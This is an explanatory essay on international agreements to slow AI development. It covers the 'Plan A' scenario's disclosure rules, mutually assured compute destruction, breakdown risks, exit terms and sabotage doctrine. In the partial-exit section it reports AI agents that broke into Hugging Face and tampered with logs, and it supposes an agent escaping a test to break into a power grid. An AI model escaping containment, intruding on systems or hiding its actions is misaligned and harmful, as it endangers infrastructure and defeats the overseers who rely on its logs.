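How much research each side gives away depends on the disclosure rules. Plan A's designers considered three versions:

- *Total research transparency* makes all training code and algorithms public. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of the data stay secret.
- *Filtered transparency* lets selected auditors and researchers see the code, but isolates them for a long time and releases only agreed safety information.
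- *Algorithmic security* isolates them almost completely, so that the outside world receives only an occasional yes or no.

One of the plan's contributors has estimated how much of the world's AI progress a covert project could use under each version. The inputs are judgements, but the arithmetic is simple. The contributor assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a covert project can benefit from by stealing finished weights. So

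usable progress = 0.5 × leaked share of algorithms and data + 0.5 × leaked share of weights.

| Disclosure rules | Algorithms and data that leak | Weights that leak | Progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

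The contributor's table labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended", but the totals are correct only if the figures are the share that leaks. If the label were right, full publication would be the safest option, at about 22%, and sealed laboratories the leakiest, at 43%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed equal split. Under total transparency, a covert project could use about 56% of progress if algorithms and data accounted for 80% of it, and about 21% if they accounted for 20%.

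Secrecy would protect State A less well against State B than against a covert project. If State B's auditors have spent years inside State A's laboratories, they will take home what they learned when the agreement ends. Secrecy also gives the public less information while the agreement lasts. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter responded to a proposal for tighter secrecy by conceding that it would have benefits but warning that it would probably make people worse at judging AI's risks.

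### Chips within the rival's reach

Plan A's main answer to a breakdown concerns the chips. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a world that deliberately enters "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each of the two leading states can destroy the other's new computing. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. While the deal lasts, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada, next to the United States.
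2. American chips keep running only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States.
3. If the deal breaks down, both sides stop the messages. Each also destroys its own data centres as it leaves, so that the other cannot take them over.
4. Both fall back on "cold storage", an agreed reserve of chips that survives the breakdown. Its size reflects the balance of power before the deal.

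One contributor explains the choice to put the data centres close to the rival. If they were far away, the two sides might fight over them, one side might seize and hold some, or both might leave them standing because destroying them would cost too much. When a site is close to the rival, the owner knows it cannot defend it and so has a strong reason to blow it up itself, without anyone needing to bomb it.

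The reserve could also grow more useful over time. The parties might add models built with expensive safety features, and chips that can run only those models.

Plan A needs all this because it keeps building chips while it slows research. The extra computing lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, but if the deal fails, far more computing is available for a race than at the start. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses this danger in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Forethought supports the plan's basic logic but doubts that the destruction would happen.

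### Whether the sequence would work

In the scenario's example of a serious dispute, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and eventually agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should narrow the range of possible outcomes, whereas this one leaves the result to whoever can threaten more. If the bargaining failed, the plan's only remaining step would be destruction.

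A breakdown might also leave very little time. The main fear is an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing advance in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's AI computing grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with the computing of 2030 would then take

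365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and

365 ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days, or 14 hours, in 2040.

State A needed three weeks in earlier examples to inspect, decide and respond, which would be too long even in 2033. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold increase makes the explosion five times faster. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would take about 23 days. But a state that broke the deal could also start using algorithms that the parties had published and then banned as too dangerous, which would speed up the explosion again.

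Destruction would have to be almost complete. By 2040 the world would have about 10,000 times the computing of 2030, so if 1% of the chips survived, they would still amount to 100 times the 2030 total. Uneven destruction would be worse. Forethought gives the planned shares:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active computing in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of the cold-storage reserve | 80% | 8% | 12% |

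Suppose the whole reserve equals the computing power of 2030, or 1 unit. If the United States lost everything outside its reserve, it would have 0.8 units left. If China saved just 1% of its 2,000 active units, it would have about 20 units, 25 times as much as the United States.

Forethought suggests that a state could save its chips by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanisms, disrupting the rival's military operations and flying in troops to defend the sites. Forethought would therefore ban each owner from keeping forces anywhere near its own data centres.

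However, that ban would make seizure easier. The "continue" messages would not protect American chips in Mongolia from China, because China sends them. If Chinese troops captured the site, China could keep sending them. The United States would have to destroy its chips before the troops reached them, perhaps within hours, and a president might hesitate to give the order.

A third power complicates matters. If Europe reached the frontier and put some data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States could not destroy all of Europe's computing without China's help. Europe and China could also break the deal together.

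Forethought worries most that a government might not choose to destroy the other side's data centres. China might leave American data centres alone after an American violation for fear of losing its own, just as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Destroying them would gain China little in the race, since the reserve would leave it with a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half. The United States would also have copied out its newest models and algorithms before the strike.

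To stop the violator from rebuilding, China would have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry too. Forethought thinks these would make up most of the physical economy by then, and cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a small early example of the resistance to expect.

Forethought suggests that as computing grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance for humans to recognise a false alarm. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of acting by mistake, it would have almost a 10% chance of doing so within ten years. Removing human approval would also conflict with the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

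The incentive to strike first comes from the same weaknesses. A well-prepared violator would corrupt the monitoring, secretly start an intelligence explosion and keep copying the results to safety. It would attack the other side's data centres as soon as that side noticed. A government that suspects its rival of preparing this has a reason to do it first. The reserve adds another incentive, because a complete breakdown would raise America's computing advantage over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

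Even perfect destruction of the chips would not restore the balance that existed before the agreement. China would go back to having a small share of the chips, but it would still have years of published algorithms and, Forethought expects, the latest chip technology.

Forethought leans towards instead starting with a halt to new chips and chip factories, while allowing slow progress through better algorithms. Fewer chips would then be available when the deal ended, and the parties could later switch to building more, which would be much easier than destroying existing factories. But algorithms leak to covert projects, and the most efficient methods may also be the hardest to supervise, for instance if a model no longer reasons in words that people can read.

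Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. If the parties to an agreement think exit is likely, the argument for building fewer chips seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat.

### How likely a breakdown is

One Plan A contributor estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Another estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or forces a response because it is on course to do so. Both figures are judgements, because there has been no such deal to base them on.

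A 50% risk of breakdown over ten years is about 6.7% a year, or 19% in the first three years, if the yearly risk is constant. It probably isn't, because a change of government could raise it suddenly. The growing stock of chips would make a later breakdown more dangerous than an early one. The 50% also includes deals that only weaken, so the chance of the full destruction sequence should be lower.

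The contributor who gave the 20% estimate considers breakdown the more neglected risk. They put the chance of a great future at 95% if a ten-year Plan A goes well, 50% with ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown.

These numbers allow a rough test of whether the deal is worth making. Suppose, pessimistically, that the 50% and 20% risks never overlap and that either one always ends in disaster. Plan A then turns out well in 95% of the remaining 30% of cases, or 28.5% of the time, compared with 20% without a deal. If a successful Plan A led to a great future only 60% of the time, the total would fall to 18%, slightly worse than having no deal. So the decision depends at least as much on what the parties could achieve before a breakdown as on the danger of one.

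### Leaving without the chips

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose dealing with a state's chips before it leaves the agreement. A large member that left with its data centres intact could end the planned halt within months.

During its 12 months' notice, the departing state must help the technical body certify that the state will be unable to train, modify or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must either send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the body approves, or make them permanently unusable. After the state leaves, the remaining parties may still take "protective actions" against it if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

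A state that leaves the agreement but has surrendered its chips and remains under threat is still almost as constrained as a member. Governments would foresee this, and those that could make their own chips might prefer not to join. Enforcement is also doubtful, because nobody could compel the United States or China to hand over its data centres.

The terms are worst for a state that leaves because it can no longer verify the agreement. State A would have to give its chips to the same body whose monitoring it had stopped trusting, and if State B were cheating, it would keep its hidden chips.

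The best reply is that the danger does not depend on membership. If a training run could produce an AI that nobody can control, it is as dangerous in a country that has left as in one that never joined. The draft does not promise to leave non-members alone, so a state could face protective actions even if it never joined. Joining adds a duty to disarm when leaving, which matters far more to the two leading powers than to a country with few chips. The legal argument is weaker than the practical one, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has never accepted it, and a state that had left would say that it no longer accepted this one.

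The parties could soften the terms by requiring chips to be stored instead of surrendered. State A's chips and a matching share of State B's might be sealed and held in a neutral country, and State A would get its chips back if an inquiry found that State B had cheated. State A could then leave over its doubts without being the only side to lose the use of its chips. This would not suit the two-state agreement, which never limited how many chips either side could use.

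### Sabotage as a fallback

If an agreement ends without any arrangement for the chips, each state can still try to stop the other's most dangerous projects by stealth or force. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a doctrine published in 2025, regard this as deterrence, because a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. They might covertly spoil a training run or, in the extreme case, attack the data centre.

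The supporters argue that states will sabotage such projects anyway, because doing so is fairly easy. They want governments to prepare openly, with a clear series of escalating steps, and hope the threat would slow the race and keep any one country from winning it. The blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls Plan A's mutual destruction a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A both governments would agree to it beforehand and place their data centres accordingly.

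Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Barack Obama, discusses similar options for a United States that has fallen behind China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The article says that bombing Chinese data centres would in effect be a declaration of war, and it raises the question of how the United States would know that China had the AI it feared.

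That question is harder after an exit, when State A has only its own intelligence. If that intelligence detects only 30% of dangerous projects, there might be just a 40% chance that the project exists when an alarm sounds, as in the earlier example of weak monitoring. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more often than right. If the government waited for two independent alarms, the chance would rise to 80%, but it would detect only 9% of dangerous projects.

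State A would also need to decide which projects to attack. Once the agreement has ended, a large training run breaks no rule, and State B may sincerely regard its own as routine. Unless the two governments have told each other which projects they would not tolerate, the threat of attack cannot deter State B from starting one.

Sabotage may not gain much time either. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if an attack only interrupts training, they lose only the work done since the last copy and the time needed for repairs. Destroying the data center does more damage but carries the greatest risk of war. Some critics add that MAIM itself encourages a first strike, and they would rather make AI systems harder to attack. A state that expects sabotage will spread out its chips, bury them and stop answering questions. If State B does this, State A might lose the ability to monitor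 its projects after coming to depend on it.

### Leaving only part of the agreement

State A could instead stop the obligations it no longer trusts and keep the rest. Russia did something similar when it suspended New START but went on announcing its missile launches. For the two-state agreement, a partial exit might look like this:

| Obligation | After a partial exit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious AI incidents | Continue | An accident is less likely to look like an attack |
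| Chip counts at declared sites | Continue | Each side can see large movements of chips |
| Monitoring devices | Stay in place, with their records sealed on site | Inspectors can resume without vetting new equipment |
| Advance notice of training runs | Stops | State A no longer reveals its plans to a possible cheat |

Incident notices are probably the most valuable part of the agreement to keep. Suppose that, a week after the exit, one of State A's AI agents escapes a test and breaks into State B's power grid. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tampered with logs to hide what they did. If this agent did the same, State B's investigators might well mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. A quick message from State A could prevent retaliation and would reveal little about State A's best models. State B might not believe the message, but it would be more likely to if earlier notices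 had proved accurate.

Continuing the chip counts after an exit would limit how far each side's fears could grow. Suppose State A thinks there is a 20% chance that State B has a large secret project. After a full exit, State A's own intelligence has a 10% chance of detecting such a project and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if there is none. If no alarm is raised, State A's estimate falls only to 19%. If continued chip counts raised the chance of detection to 50%, with the same false-alarm rate, the estimate would fall to 12%.

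State B may refuse such an arrangement, because it would lose the advance notice that made the agreement worthwhile and still have to admit inspectors. State A would probably have to let State B stop its own declarations too. The agreement would also need a clause allowing partial withdrawal.

Rejoining the agreement needs its own rules, and the two governments could agree on them most easily at the start. The returning state would have to declare the chips it had acquired since leaving, and inspectors would have to count all its chips again. If one team could check 5,000 chips a day, ten teams would need 40 days for 2 million chips. Sealed devices would shorten the work at sites where nobody had moved anything.

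The parties would also have to decide whether to forgive what a returning state did while it was outside the agreement. Without an amnesty, a state that had built secret sites would have good reason to stay away. But if the agreement capped chips, a full amnesty would let a state leave, build as many chips as it liked and return with all of them. The parties could avoid this by forgiving the construction but putting any chips above the cap into storage. The two-state agreement has no cap, so its parties could offer a full amnesty to any state that declared its sites within a fixed time.

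Trust might be easier to rebuild in steps. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, and a state that had left could return the same way. It could begin with incident notices and chip counts and, once those had worked for some months, resume declaring its training runs.

An easy return also makes leaving more tempting, because State A can act on weaker evidence. The parties might accept more frequent exits if each was short and both sides kept exchanging data. A full exit makes more sense once State A has proof that State B is using the remaining exchanges to cheat, for instance by sending false incident notices or moving chips between counts.
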